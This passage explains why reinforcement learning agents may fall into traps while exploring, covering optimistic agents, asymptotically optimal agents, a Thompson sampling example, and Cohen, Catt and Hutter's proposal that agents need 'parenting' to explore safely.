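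The optimist's choice looks good when judged by the number of errors. If red is a trap, the optimist makes one error by pressing it. An agent that always presses blue avoids that error, but if red leads to the treasure, it makes an error at every step.

Sunehag and Hutter propose ruling out potential disasters before choosing optimistically, which would remove the red button. The agent would then earn 0.9 at every step, and the guarantees would compare it only with policies that never press red. This works if the designer can give the agent a short list of environments that includes the real dangers. With the class of all computable environments, it would rule out every action, because for any action there is a computable environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever. Their bounds also apply directly if the environment is safe, meaning that the same best value is attainable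 from every history that can occur.

Agents other than optimists also fall into traps. Leike and colleagues warn that any asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because it might contain hidden treasure. An agent that never presses red fails in the environment where red leads to the treasure, so an agent guaranteed to succeed there must eventually press it. Suppose a Thompson agent assigns the treasure a probability of only 0.01. Pressing blue gives no evidence about red, so this probability stays the same. The agent has about a 63% chance of pressing red within 100 draws and is certain to press it eventually.

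In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it decides the risk is too high. They suggest that the field needs more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why they did not just recommend Bayesian agents. The reply was that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost every policy is optimal under some universal prior. A Bayesian agent balances learning against safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but it may still get the balance wrong. In its simplest form, parenting would help such an agent explore safely, much as the mentor does for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.
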